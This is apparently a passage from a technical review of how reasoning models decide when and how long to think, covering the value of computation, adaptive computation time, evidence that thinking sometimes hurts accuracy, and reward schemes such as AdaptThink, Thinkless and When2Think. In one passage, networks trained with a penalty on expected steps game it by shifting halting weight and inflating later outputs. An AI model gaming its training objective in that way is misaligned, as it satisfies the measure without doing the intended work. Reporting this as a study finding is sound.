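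The method did badly on a grid where the wind carried the agent away from its goal while it planned. Planning for one to three rounds at the start was close to optimal, but the myopic agent sometimes drifted into unfamiliar places, where it had to plan again and drifted further. Lin and colleagues also tried predicting several rounds ahead, but performance got worse because each prediction built on the errors of the one before. Looking further ahead helps only if the agent can predict its own thinking fairly accurately.

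### Learning to estimate the value

Callaway and colleagues learned an estimate in advance. They started from the observation that if decisions get better with more computation, the benefit of computing must lie between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the myopic benefit of a single computation, and the upper one is the benefit of perfect information. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the value of a computation c in belief state b as:

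VOC(c, b) ≈ w₁·VOI₁(c, b) + w₂·VPI(b) + w₃·VPI_sub(c, b) − w₄·cost(c)

VOI₁ is the myopic benefit before costs, VPI is the benefit of perfect information about everything, and VPI_sub is the benefit of perfect information about only the matters that c bears on. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, and w₄ is at least 1 to allow for the cost of later computations. The method sets the weights by testing different values on thousands of simulated problems and keeping the ones that earn the most, using a search procedure that needs to test only a few sets of weights. The agent then follows the usual stopping rule, with the estimate in place of the exact value.

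Their simplest test was to predict one of two outcomes after up to 29 noisy pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each piece. The learned policy came within about 5% of the best possible score at every penalty they tried. It beat the myopic rule by 20% on average where the best policy used more than one piece of evidence. In an analysis of the exact values, all the weight fell on the myopic benefit when the penalty was high, so looking further ahead mattered only when it was low.

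| Test | Learned policy | Myopic rule | Blinkered policy | Always deliberating fully | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 2 to 5 options | 0.654 | 0.60 | 0.656 | 0.20 | 0.660 |
| Planning a path, all tree sizes | 0.392 | 0.307 | 0.368 | −1.740 | Too slow to compute |

The scores are average reward minus a penalty for deliberation, and in the planning test they are also divided by the length of the path. A general-purpose neural network trained by reinforcement learning scored only 0.58 on the choice among options, even with more than five times as much practice. The hand-designed features seem to account for much of the difference.

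Callaway and colleagues then counted the time spent on metareasoning in a version of the tornado problem with 10 or 30 cities and 24 hours to decide. Choosing the next simulation took one to three milliseconds, while they assumed each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when they allowed several seconds for each choice, the manager had time for at most one fewer simulation. She made better evacuation decisions than a manager who divided the simulations equally among the cities, and her advantage was larger with 30 cities, where choosing well matters more. The comparison leaves out training time, which is reasonable if the manager uses the same weights for many storms.

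The method needs an exact model of how each computation changes the agent's beliefs. In the simulations, that model is a simple rule about tallies, but nobody has one for a paragraph of a language model's thinking. The time needed to compute the value of perfect information exactly also grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

### Adaptive computation time

A neural network can learn when to stop without such a model. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) adds a halting unit to networks that read a sequence one item at a time and normally perform one step of computation per item. The unit outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step, and the network keeps computing on the same item until these numbers add up to at least 0.99. The network's output is then an average over all the steps, weighted by the halting numbers, except that the last step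 gets whatever weight remains. Because the output changes smoothly with these weights, ordinary training can adjust the halting unit along with the rest of the network.

Left to itself, the network would compute for as long as possible in order to avoid errors. So Graves added a penalty to the training objective:

L̂ = L + τP

L is the prediction error, P measures the total computation, and τ sets how heavily computation is penalized relative to error. Graves had to choose τ by hand, and the networks were very sensitive to it. He suggested that τ could be chosen in a more principled way if computing time and errors had a common unit, such as money.

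One test was to decide whether a list of up to 64 binary digits contained an odd number of ones. Networks without the halting unit were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With it, the average error was below 5% for computation penalties up to 0.03. At intermediate penalties, the amount of computation grew in proportion to the number of digits. When the penalty was too high, the networks used about the same amount of computation regardless of the list's length, and their errors rose sharply on long lists. On a test of chained logical operations, networks trained with a high penalty took only one step per item, as if they had no halting unit. A gate trained with too high a penalty can therefore end up treating all prompts alike.

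Lower time penalties didn't always lead to sensible allocation of computation. Some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate one logical operation, the easiest case in the test, and the best networks for sorting numbers used about nine times the computation to halve the error from 12% to 6%. Graves also found that when he penalised the expected number of steps instead, networks learned to keep the penalty low while still relying on later steps. They put most of the halting weight on the first step, then made the later results so large that they dominated the average.

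Adaptive computation barely improved character-by-character prediction of Wikipedia text, but it did show where a network used more computation. One network took extra steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops, perhaps to prepare for the next word or clause. It took no extra steps on two identification numbers, whose digits it couldn't predict however long it computed. The halting unit had learned to distinguish characters that were hard to predict from those where extra computation helped, using only the network's prediction errors and a penalty on extra steps.

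### What a learned gate inherits

The gate in a hybrid reasoning model is closer to Graves's halting unit than to the formula of Callaway and colleagues. It maps the model's internal representation of the prompt directly to a choice, without listing possible results or calculating how much each would improve the answer, so it takes almost no time. The gate can also avoid the myopic mistake, because training can reward the answer reached after long thinking even if none of the early steps would have changed it.

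But its estimate can only be as good as the features it depends on. Callaway and colleagues derived their features from an explicit account of what is uncertain and what is at stake, so their estimate rises when a mistake becomes more serious. A gate has only the features that the model's training happened to produce. If two prompts have the same features, the gate has to treat them the same way, even if thinking would help much more on one than on the other. For example, a gate that registered only the numbers and units in a question couldn't distinguish a rise of 10 °C from a reading of 10 °C.

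## Difficulty, uncertainty and the gain from thinking

A gate could plausibly learn to detect how hard a prompt is and how unsure the model is about the answer. Both are somewhat related to the gain from thinking, and people often treat all three as the same thing. *DyCon* (2026), for example, recommends that a model estimate how difficult a problem is, answer easy problems quickly and reserve deliberate reasoning for hard ones. That rule fails when a prompt is too hard for thinking to help, or when it looks easy but isn't.

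### How the three quantities differ

A question can be difficult because it takes a lot of work or because a model often gets it wrong. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the first meaning, defining a question's complexity as the number of elementary steps in its shortest correct solution. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the second, measuring how many of a model's attempts are correct. These measures don't always agree. Adding two 12-digit numbers takes at least a dozen steps, but a model that writes them out will rarely make a mistake. The earlier question about a temperature rise of 10 °C takes one multiplication, but a model that misreads it will get it wrong every time.

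Uncertainty concerns the model's own beliefs about the answer. If a user asks whether the coin in her closed hand shows heads, the model should be as unsure as it can be, but thinking won't help because it has no information about how the coin landed. On the temperature question, the model may be sure of a wrong answer that a few lines of working could correct.

Let p₀ be the model's chance of a correct answer without thinking. Since its chance with thinking lies between 0 and 1, the gain from thinking has limits:

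−p₀ ≤ gain ≤ 1 − p₀

A model that is right 99% of the time without thinking can gain at most one percentage point, so thinking about easy prompts is rarely worthwhile. If the model is right 40% of the time, the gain could be anything from −40 to +60 points, and we can't tell from the prompt's difficulty where in that range it falls. The model's uncertainty limits the gain it should expect in a similar way. If it is 70% sure of its answer, it should expect to gain at most 30 points, however long it thinks. If it is overconfident, the gain could exceed 30 points.

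Doubts that a model writes down while thinking are a poor guide too. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of small open models. The thinking models expressed uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, against 4% to 28% for the others. Responses that expressed uncertainty were 14 to 16 percentage points less likely to be correct. But when a thinking model attempted the same mathematics problems repeatedly, its attempts with and without such doubts were about equally accurate. The doubts seem to have indicated which questions were harder, but not which attempts were going wrong.

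### Four cases

The table gives made-up figures for four kinds of prompt. As before, a correct answer is worth $1 and thinking costs $20 per million tokens.

| Case | Example | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking | Thinking tokens | Net value of thinking | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right either way | Name the capital of Australia | 99% | 99% | 300 | −0.6 cents | Wasted thinking |
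| Helped | Count the differences of two squares up to 2026 | 40% | 95% | 6,000 | +43 cents | Harmful skip |
| Beyond the model | Factor a 600-digit product of two primes without tools | 0% | 0% | 30,000 | −60 cents | Thinking without result |
| Harmed | "My car is already at the car wash down the road. Should I walk or drive there to collect it?" | 90% | 60% | 2,000 | −34 cents | Damage |

Wasted thinking means thinking about a prompt that the model would have answered correctly anyway. The term excludes the factoring problem, where the model is wrong with or without thinking, even though the loss there is a hundred times as large. In the car-wash example, the user has to walk because the car isn't there to drive. A model that thinks about the question may instead give the answer to a similar, familiar puzzle, in which the owner has to drive the car to get it washed.

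Suppose a gate detects difficulty perfectly and turns on thinking whenever the model would probably be wrong without it. The model then thinks about both the competition problem and the factoring problem, and uses five sixths of its tokens on the factoring. It gains 43 cents on the competition problem and loses 60 on the factoring, so it does 17 cents worse than a model that never thinks. It would do better only if prompts like the competition problem were more than 1.4 times as common as prompts like the factoring problem. Difficulty can therefore be a good guide to when to think on a school mathematics test, where a capable model can solve nearly everything, but a bad one when many requests are beyond the model even with thinking.

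The cases describe averages, while a harmful skip or damage happens on a particular attempt. On the competition problem, 40% of attempts would have been right without thinking, so skipping does no harm on those. The gain is the difference between two rates:

gain = P(wrong without thinking, right with it) − P(right without thinking, wrong with it)

If thinking about the competition problem changes the answer from wrong to right in 57% of attempts and from right to wrong in 2%, the gain is 55 percentage points. A gain of zero could mean that thinking changes nothing, or that it corrects as many answers as it spoils. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish, within a single stretch of reasoning, between continuing harmlessly after reaching the right answer and continuing until the answer becomes wrong.

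### Thinking length rises with difficulty

Most reasoning models write more on harder prompts. To test this, Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and programming, and made 30 versions of each, in which version N required the same operation, such as updating a matrix, N times. For each of 11 models, the rank correlation between N and the length of the reasoning, which is 1 if the reasoning always gets longer as N rises, was between 0.875 and 0.995. The smallest DeepSeek model had the weakest correlation, with almost none on programming questions and a negative one on language questions.

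They also joined 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics questions into single prompts. If reasoning length were proportional to the work required, a joint prompt would take about as many tokens as the two questions take separately. The actual lengths differed from that sum by 32% to 53% on average. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens to square a number but only 817 to add several numbers and square the total, and it was right less often on the simpler question (38% against 50%). Length nearly always rose with the number of steps in the study, so The Decoder's headline, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, describes an exception.

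Zhang and colleagues propose that a model's reasoning should ideally be proportional to a question's complexity. The value of computation supports this only for questions that the model can solve and that are worth the tokens. Under the proportional rule, a question that takes a million steps should get the most thinking, even if the model has no chance of finishing. The best evidence for the rule comes from fine-tuning four small models on solutions chosen so that the solution to a compound question was about as long as the solutions to its parts combined. This raised their average accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.2 to 5.0 points, compared with 1.7 to 3.0 points for fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct solutions. But the researchers used only questions that a stronger model had answered correctly, so the models saw no examples of questions too hard to solve.

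Another way to measure difficulty is to time people. In a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues, the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correlated with human response times, at an average of 0.57 across problems of the same type and 0.97 across types of task. Hu and Wang (2026) followed this up in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, running OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on arithmetic, syllogisms, logic puzzles, relational reasoning and intuitive judgments. The correlation across types of task stayed at 0.89 at all three levels, which suggests that it doesn't depend on how much the models think. Harder arithmetic problems took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons.

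However, the effort setting barely changed the length of the reasoning, and didn't change it at all on arithmetic, so the test couldn't show much about what happens when a model thinks substantially more. Hu and Wang conclude that the models learned in training how to divide tokens among problems, and that the setting acts mainly as an upper limit. They also cite Vankov and colleagues, who found that effort had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. A model can therefore divide its tokens among problems much as people divide their time, but the extra tokens users can ask for add little.

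### Persisting on questions the model can't answer

He and colleagues examined whether longer reasoning goes with better answers on hard questions. They sampled many answers from three Qwen3 models to each question in two sets of mathematics problems, then grouped the questions by how often the model was right. Accuracy stayed high at almost any length on questions the model got right more than three quarters of the time, and low at every length on those it got right a quarter of the time or less. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct answer and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer.

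Some of this follows from the method. Questions that a model rarely answers correctly will show low accuracy at most lengths, whatever effect thinking has. The lengths also varied naturally, so the longest answers may have been long because the model was not making progress. The researchers partly addressed this by training the smallest model to write less. Its accuracy on the hardest questions stayed about the same or rose slightly, and it improved on many questions that it had previously answered correctly a quarter to half of the time.

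Difficulty was a better guide in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), which used the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, graded by difficulty. The best budget rose from about 1,000 tokens at level 1 to about 7,500 at level 5, the hardest. Together, the two studies suggest that models should think longer on harder problems up to the limit of what they can solve, and much less beyond it. A gate can't locate that limit from difficulty alone.

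People seem to give up on hopeless problems more readily than models do. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) separates noticing that a problem is difficult from deciding how much more work to do on it. Wang compared 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles with the reasoning of six open models on the same puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer reasoning, although the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about a quarter longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about a quarter longer than their successful ones.

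Some people who failed gave up early. They made a median of 16 changes to the puzzle grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of similar length. The results for intuitive questions were similar. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, though each model made only five to eight errors there.

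Thinking for a long time and then failing isn't necessarily a bad choice, since the decision to continue comes before anyone knows the outcome. Each model also answered each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by the same model. Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen budgets on the same problem, which would show whether the chance of success is still rising at the point where models continue and people stop.

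### Tasks where thinking adds little or hurts

Thinking has a mixed record on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li et al., 2026) tested nine models on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. The cleanest comparisons are for two Qwen3 models, each run with thinking on and off.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on |
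|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench (many mental states) | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Thinking helped in three comparisons and hurt in three, and on HiToM it helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one. Many individual answers also changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. On HiToM's most complex questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without it. Always thinking would get 107 right, never thinking would get 97, and a gate that always picked the better mode would get 146. Some of those differences are probably lucky guesses among multiple-choice options, which no gate could predict, so a real gate would get fewer than 146.

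Gong and colleagues also found that accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% to 69.3% when they raised OpenAI's o3 from its lowest to its highest effort setting. They take this as a sign that prolonged thinking harms social reasoning. But they limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and DeepSeek-R1's mistakes cluster at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would cut off English text. Some models may have reached the limit before finishing. That would also explain why making Qwen3-8B stop thinking after 1,500 tokens raised its HiToM score to 70.6%, above its score in either thinking or non-thinking mode.

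On LogiQA2, a set of logical reading questions, Nyandwi and colleagues found that ordinary models scored 58.4% and thinking models 54.1%. The ordinary models skipped steps in 34.2% of responses, compared with 20.3% for the thinking models, and the researchers suggest that success on the test depends mainly on recognising the form of an argument quickly. The models were related but trained differently, which may account for the gap. Thinking models did better on four of the other benchmarks.

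Thinking can also improve a model's overall accuracy while making it worse at the task it is used for. A safety filter, for example, scores each message, and its operator may set the threshold so that it blocks no more than 1% of harmless messages. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that under this limit, a version of Llama 3 trained for the task caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered at once and only 13.8% when it thought first, even though thinking made it more accurate overall.

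The cause was overconfidence. Thinking pushed the scores towards 0 or 1 whether or not the verdict was right. In one example, the model initially gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe, but after reasoning it gave 99%, so it had become more certain and less accurate. When many harmless messages score that high, the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid flagging them, and the filter then misses most of the unsafe ones.

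The same study includes an exception, in which QwQ-32B checked whether answers to questions about Covid-19 matched their sources. It caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with thinking and 26.6% without, because thinking produced few false alarms on that set. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the figure to 79.2%. So whether thinking about a message is worthwhile can depend on how the operator uses the score, which a gate can't determine from the message.

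### Results on newer models

Thinking still improves newer models on most broad tests. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) found that thinking raised the accuracy of all 13 open models tested on questions about images, and of 12 on questions about video. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested models on 820 new problems that require several kinds of reasoning at once. Gemma 4 31B scored about one point higher with thinking than without, where the scores of all the models spanned about three points. Additional thinking brought diminishing returns.

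Thinking also still hurts performance on some kinds of prompt. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reports tests on questions whose answer depends on an unstated constraint, and on altered versions without the constraint. When Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 thought first, they kept applying the constraint to the altered versions and got at most 22% of them right. Their scores on the original versions stayed within five points of their scores without thinking. Increasing the thinking budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens made almost no difference.

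*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found that thinking raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points on 100 trick questions. Both models did worse with thinking in some categories, but each category has only five questions, so those losses may be due to chance. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B sometimes did better without thinking on tasks that involve manipulating individual characters, while Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same either way on tasks it had nearly mastered.

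The evidence that more effort hurts social reasoning looks weaker. In *OmniToM* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the beliefs of characters in stories with 93.0% accuracy without thinking and 92.9% with it, and GPT-5 scored 92.0% at low effort and 92.5% at medium. That comparison covers only 21 stories and excludes high effort, but it shows neither the large loss seen in o3 nor a worthwhile gain. The LogiQA2 comparison covers only models with up to nine billion parameters, and Chegini and colleagues tested no model released after 2025, so these results may not apply to current models.

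Some newer models also think at length with little gain. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three open models predicted how individual people had answered survey questions. Thinking changed their accuracy by at most two points and made them take 3 to 21 times as long, although it improved the correlation between predicted and actual answers in some settings. One likely reason is that, as with the hidden coin, the prompt lacked much of the information needed to predict each person's answers.

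*Claw-Eval* (2026) gives the clearest sign that the gain depends on the model as well as the task. It ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 161 tasks for AI agents at low, medium and high budgets. At the high budget, GPT-5.4 used 2.3 times as many output tokens as at the low one, and Gemini used 2.6 times as many. Gemini's success rate rose by 23.6 points from low to high, nearly all of it between medium and high, while GPT-5.4's varied by no more than 3.7 points across the three budgets. A rule that set the budget by task difficulty alone would have given both models the same budget.

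## How models are trained to choose when to think

Developers rarely write down a rule for when a model should think. They choose a reward, and one can usually work out the rule it favours by comparing the average reward for thinking with the average reward for not thinking on a given prompt.

### Correctness minus a price per token

The simplest reward that takes account of cost is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a price for every token:

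R = correct − λT

T is the number of tokens the model generates, and λ is the price of thinking per token. Suppose that on some prompt the model is right with probability p₀ if it answers at once and p₁ if it thinks, using T₀ and T₁ tokens on average. Answering at once earns p₀ − λT₀ and thinking earns p₁ − λT₁, so thinking earns more if:

p₁ − p₀ > λ(T₁ − T₀)

The left side is the gain from thinking, and the right side is the penalty per token times the number of extra tokens. This is the value of computation for a whole stretch of thinking, calculated from true frequencies instead of the model's own estimates.

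If the gate turns on thinking with probability g, the average reward is g(p₁ − λT₁) + (1 − g)(p₀ − λT₀). Raising g changes this at the constant rate (p₁ − p₀) − λ(T₁ − T₀), so training raises g where thinking increases the average reward and lowers it elsewhere. The trainer doesn't need to know p₀ or p₁, because it can let the model attempt problems with and without thinking and reinforce the attempts that score better.

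The rule also gives a break-even price for each prompt. In the earlier examples, where a correct answer was worth a dollar, thinking breaks even at about $17 per million tokens on the unit conversion and $92 on the competition problem. Any price in between favours thinking on the competition problem but not on the unit conversion. A price of zero, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, favours thinking wherever it helps at all and doesn't discourage thinking that makes no difference. A model with several effort settings needs a different price for each.

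### When reinforcement learning produces thinking at all

This rule assumes a model that can already think usefully. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, asked where that ability comes from. In their framework, an agent has ordinary actions, which affect the world and can earn a reward, and thought actions, which change only its internal state. A language model's thinking tokens are thought actions because the software that grades the answer ignores them.

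Every step before a reward, including a thought, multiplies the reward by a factor d slightly below 1, so the same reward is worth less after more thinking. An agent that would earn v₀ by acting now and v₁ after k thoughts should think if dᵏv₁ > v₀. With d = 0.9, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time without thinking should think once if that raises its success rate above about 44%. An agent that already succeeds more than 90% of the time should never think, even if one thought would guarantee success.

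Hanna and Corrado proved that an agent with the best possible policy never thinks, because it could immediately take whatever action it would have chosen after thinking. They also proved that the standard improvement step in reinforcement learning introduces a thought only if the agent's current policy already does better after that thought. This kind of reinforcement learning can therefore only strengthen useful thinking that the starting model already does at least occasionally.

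In one illustration, an agent moves along a line of ten positions with a goal at the right-hand end. It starts with a bad policy in one internal state, where it always walks away from the goal, and a good policy in another. After one round of improvement, the agent thinks first, which switches it to the good state, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks to the goal without thinking if it is already close. After ten, it never thinks, because it has learned the right action for every position.

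They then tested whether language models meet the condition by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy without any working was at most 7.2%. When the prompt also contained the correct partial sums, so that each model only had to add the last number, accuracy was between 28.5% and 96.1%. The test shows that these models benefit from correct working, but not that they would produce it themselves.

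If the theory applies to language models, the gain from thinking on a type of prompt should shrink as training improves the model's immediate answers, and a gate has to adjust accordingly. Thinking should persist longest on prompts whose answers the model can't learn to give directly, such as a sum it has never seen.

### Rational Metareasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, were early in taking a reward for language models directly from Russell and Wefald's formula. They treated the text a model writes before its answer as the computation and scored it as:

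reward = log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | x) − 0.1 × (tokens in z)

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer and z is the chain of reasoning. The first two terms measure how much more likely the model is to give the correct answer after writing z than without it. Because y is the known answer, this measure doesn't increase when an overconfident model becomes surer of a mistake. This avoids the problem of an agent using its own faulty beliefs to judge the value of its computations.

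The training method, expert iteration, alternates between generating examples and learning from the best of them:

1. The model writes four chains of reasoning for each question. In the first round, a few worked examples in the prompt show it how.
2. The method scores each chain and subtracts the average score of the four.
3. It discards the chains that score below average. If the answers can be checked, it can also discard chains that led to a wrong one.
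4. It fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining chains, and the new model writes the chains for the next round.

De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds, increasing the number of questions from 1,024 to 4,096. The questions covered school science, common sense, school mathematics and logical deduction. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that runs a similar loop but keeps any reasoning chain that leads to a correct answer.

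| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Answering at once | 33.5% | 0 |
| | Prompted to reason | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Rational Metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Answering at once | 45.8% | 0 |
| | Prompted to reason | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Rational Metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The method used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger one. Its accuracy was slightly higher, but the margins of error overlap.

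To test whether the models had learned to adapt their reasoning or only to write less, the researchers split the test questions into easy ones, which the model had answered correctly without reasoning, and hard ones, which it hadn't. The smaller model wrote 72 tokens on easy questions and 145 on hard ones, compared with 128 and 195 for the STaR version, a cut of 44% on easy questions and 26% on hard ones. The larger model wrote 89 and 139 tokens, compared with 129.5 and 202 for STaR, a cut of 31% on both. Only the smaller model learned to adapt the length of its reasoning to the question more than its STaR version did. The split can't show whether the models reasoned longer where it helped, because the hard group includes questions that the model gets wrong even with reasoning.

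The reward may explain the uniform cut. Its log p(y | x) term, which lets the formula compare thinking with not thinking, is the same for all four chains on a question. It therefore cancels out when the method subtracts their average, and has no effect on which chains the method keeps. The method compares the chains only with one another, and includes answering at once in the comparison only if one of the four happens to be empty.

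The penalty per token is also very high. If one chain gives the correct answer a 40% chance and another gives it 90%, the second gains log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, enough to offset the penalty on only eight extra tokens. The logarithm also distorts the comparison, since it gives the same credit for raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% as from 50% to 100%.

On a set of general-knowledge questions outside the training data, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens than the STaR version but scored 36.4%, compared with 40.2%, a difference at about the limit of what chance could explain. These results show that a reward modelled on the value of computation could shorten reasoning without a clear loss of accuracy on familiar kinds of question. But the models were small and wrote a few hundred tokens at most, so the results are weak evidence about current models, which may write tens of thousands.

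### A flat charge for thinking

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, started from a different aim. They wanted a model to skip thinking as often as possible without becoming less accurate than it was before training. Turning that constraint into a penalty gives each attempt the score:

A = δ × (1 if the model skipped thinking, otherwise 0) + correct − r

Here r is the original model's success rate on the problem and δ is a bonus for skipping, which they set at 0.05. The bonus makes skipping more attractive if p₀ + 0.05 > p₁, so the model should think only when the gain exceeds five percentage points. (The skip also has to score better than the original model did, once the bonus is added.)

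The five-point threshold is the same however many tokens thinking adds. Thinking added about 700 tokens to the original 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on grade-school problems, and about 9,900 on problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The gain required per added token is therefore about 14 times as high on the grade-school problems.

The original model always thought, so on its own it would have produced no attempts without thinking for training to learn from. The researchers therefore forced half of all attempts to begin by closing the thinking section and the other half to begin with an ordinary opening word. Without this step, the model never learned to skip thinking. Its responses only became shorter, falling from about 4,900 tokens to 3,500 on competition problems before growing longer again.

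When a model skips thinking, it leaves its thinking section empty but can still write out a solution. For the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, these solutions averaged 280 tokens on school problems and 658 on harder ones. The gain in the AdaptThink rule is therefore the improvement from long exploratory thinking over a short written solution.

After training on 40,000 mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter version skipped thinking on 99.6% of the school problems, 76.6% of MATH-500 and 6.3% of the AIME problems. Its responses were 40% shorter on average, and it was two to three points more accurate than the original on average. Varying δ on the smaller model showed how much the choice of price matters:

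| δ | AIME problems on which it skipped | Accuracy on AIME | Average change in length, all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 34.8% | −33% |
| 0.05 | 40.4% | 31.0% | −53% |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 26.7% | −65% |

Even without a bonus for skipping, the model skipped thinking on half of the MATH-500 problems and 70% of the school problems. A short solution was apparently at least as good on the problems where it skipped.

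In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) charged for thinking only when it succeeded. Their reward is 1 for a correct short answer, 1 − γ for a correct answer after thinking and −1 for any wrong answer. A short answer then earns 2p₀ − 1 on average, and thinking earns (2 − γ)p₁ − 1, so thinking earns more if:

p₁ − p₀ > (γ/2) × p₁

The threshold rises with the model's accuracy when it thinks. If γ were 0.1, thinking would have to add 4.5 points on a problem the model solves 90% of the time with thinking, but only half a point on one it solves 10% of the time. On a problem it can't solve, the reward is −1 whether or not it thinks, however many tokens it uses. This may partly explain why the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model thought on every AIME problem, although it solved only 27% of them. It thought on 52% of MATH-500 problems and 13% of grade-school problems.

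The researchers also had to change how the model learned from the reward. Their starting method averaged the learning signal over all the tokens in a response, so the first token, which selects the mode, counted for much less in a long response than in a short one. Within 120 updates, the model had almost entirely stopped thinking. Giving the first token its own fixed weight solved the problem. The share of long responses then rose, and later fell as the short answers became more accurate. Hanna and Corrado's agent on the line followed a similar pattern.

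When the weight was too large, the gate instead changed so quickly that the short answers had no time to improve. It sent problems to the thinking mode according to the model's initial accuracy on them.

### A price that depends on difficulty

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, made the charge for thinking depend on both its length and the difficulty of the problem. A wrong answer earns no bonus, a correct answer without thinking earns a bonus of 0.05, and a correct answer after T tokens of thinking earns:

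0.05 × exp(−αT/τ)

Here α is 0.9 times the original model's success rate on the problem, and τ is the average length of its responses. The bonus therefore shrinks as the model writes more, fastest on easy problems. For a response of average length, the model keeps about 0.02 of the bonus on a problem the original model always solved and about 0.046 on one it solved a tenth of the time. The model loses at most 3 points by thinking on the first problem and less than half a point on the second.

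In terms of the value of computation, this counts difficulty twice. The left side of the rule already reflects difficulty, since more thinking gains little on an easy problem. A token costs the user the same on an easy problem as on a hard one, so the right side shouldn't depend on how often the model succeeds. Penalizing tokens less on hard problems encourages a model to persist on those it is unlikely to solve.

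The table applies each rule to three invented prompts. The first column of choices assumes that tokens cost $20 per million and a correct answer is worth $1. The Thinkless choices use γ = 0.1, and the When2Think choices assume that the trained model thinks as long and succeeds as often as the original.

| Prompt | Price per token | AdaptThink | Thinkless | When2Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 92% to 96% with 300 tokens | Think | Skip | Skip | Think |
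| Accuracy rises from 50% to 56% with 12,000 tokens | Skip | Think | Think | Think |
| Accuracy stays at 0% with 30,000 tokens | Skip | Skip | No preference | No preference |

All three published rewards favour thinking on the second prompt, even though it costs 24 cents and is worth six cents. Only AdaptThink discourages thinking on the hopeless third prompt.

The 1.5-billion-parameter When2Think model thought on about 20% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and more than 70% of the hardest. On the hardest problems, it used a third fewer tokens than the original model with almost the same accuracy (70.7% against 71.0%). AdaptThink scored 65.2% on the same problems, which suggests that it skipped thinking too often when thinking would have helped. On the 2024 AIME problems, When2Think solved 56% within three attempts, while the original solved 46% and used more tokens.

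The gate did not contribute to the AIME result, however, because the model thought on every problem. Shim and colleagues also trained a version without forcing it to skip thinking on half its attempts. That version did about as well on AIME and slightly better on altered grade-school problems, where it used 57% more tokens. In this method, learning to skip thinking saved tokens, and the rest of the training improved accuracy.

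### Training only the first token

Each of these methods trains the model on whole responses, which takes a lot of computing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, trained only the first token after the marker that opens the thinking section. That token either starts the thinking or closes the section at once. They first fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers, both with and without thinking. Then, in a stage called root-token policy optimization, the model attempted each problem eight times in each mode, and the update changed only the probability of the first token. They estimate that this took about 2% of the computing that AdaptThink needs.

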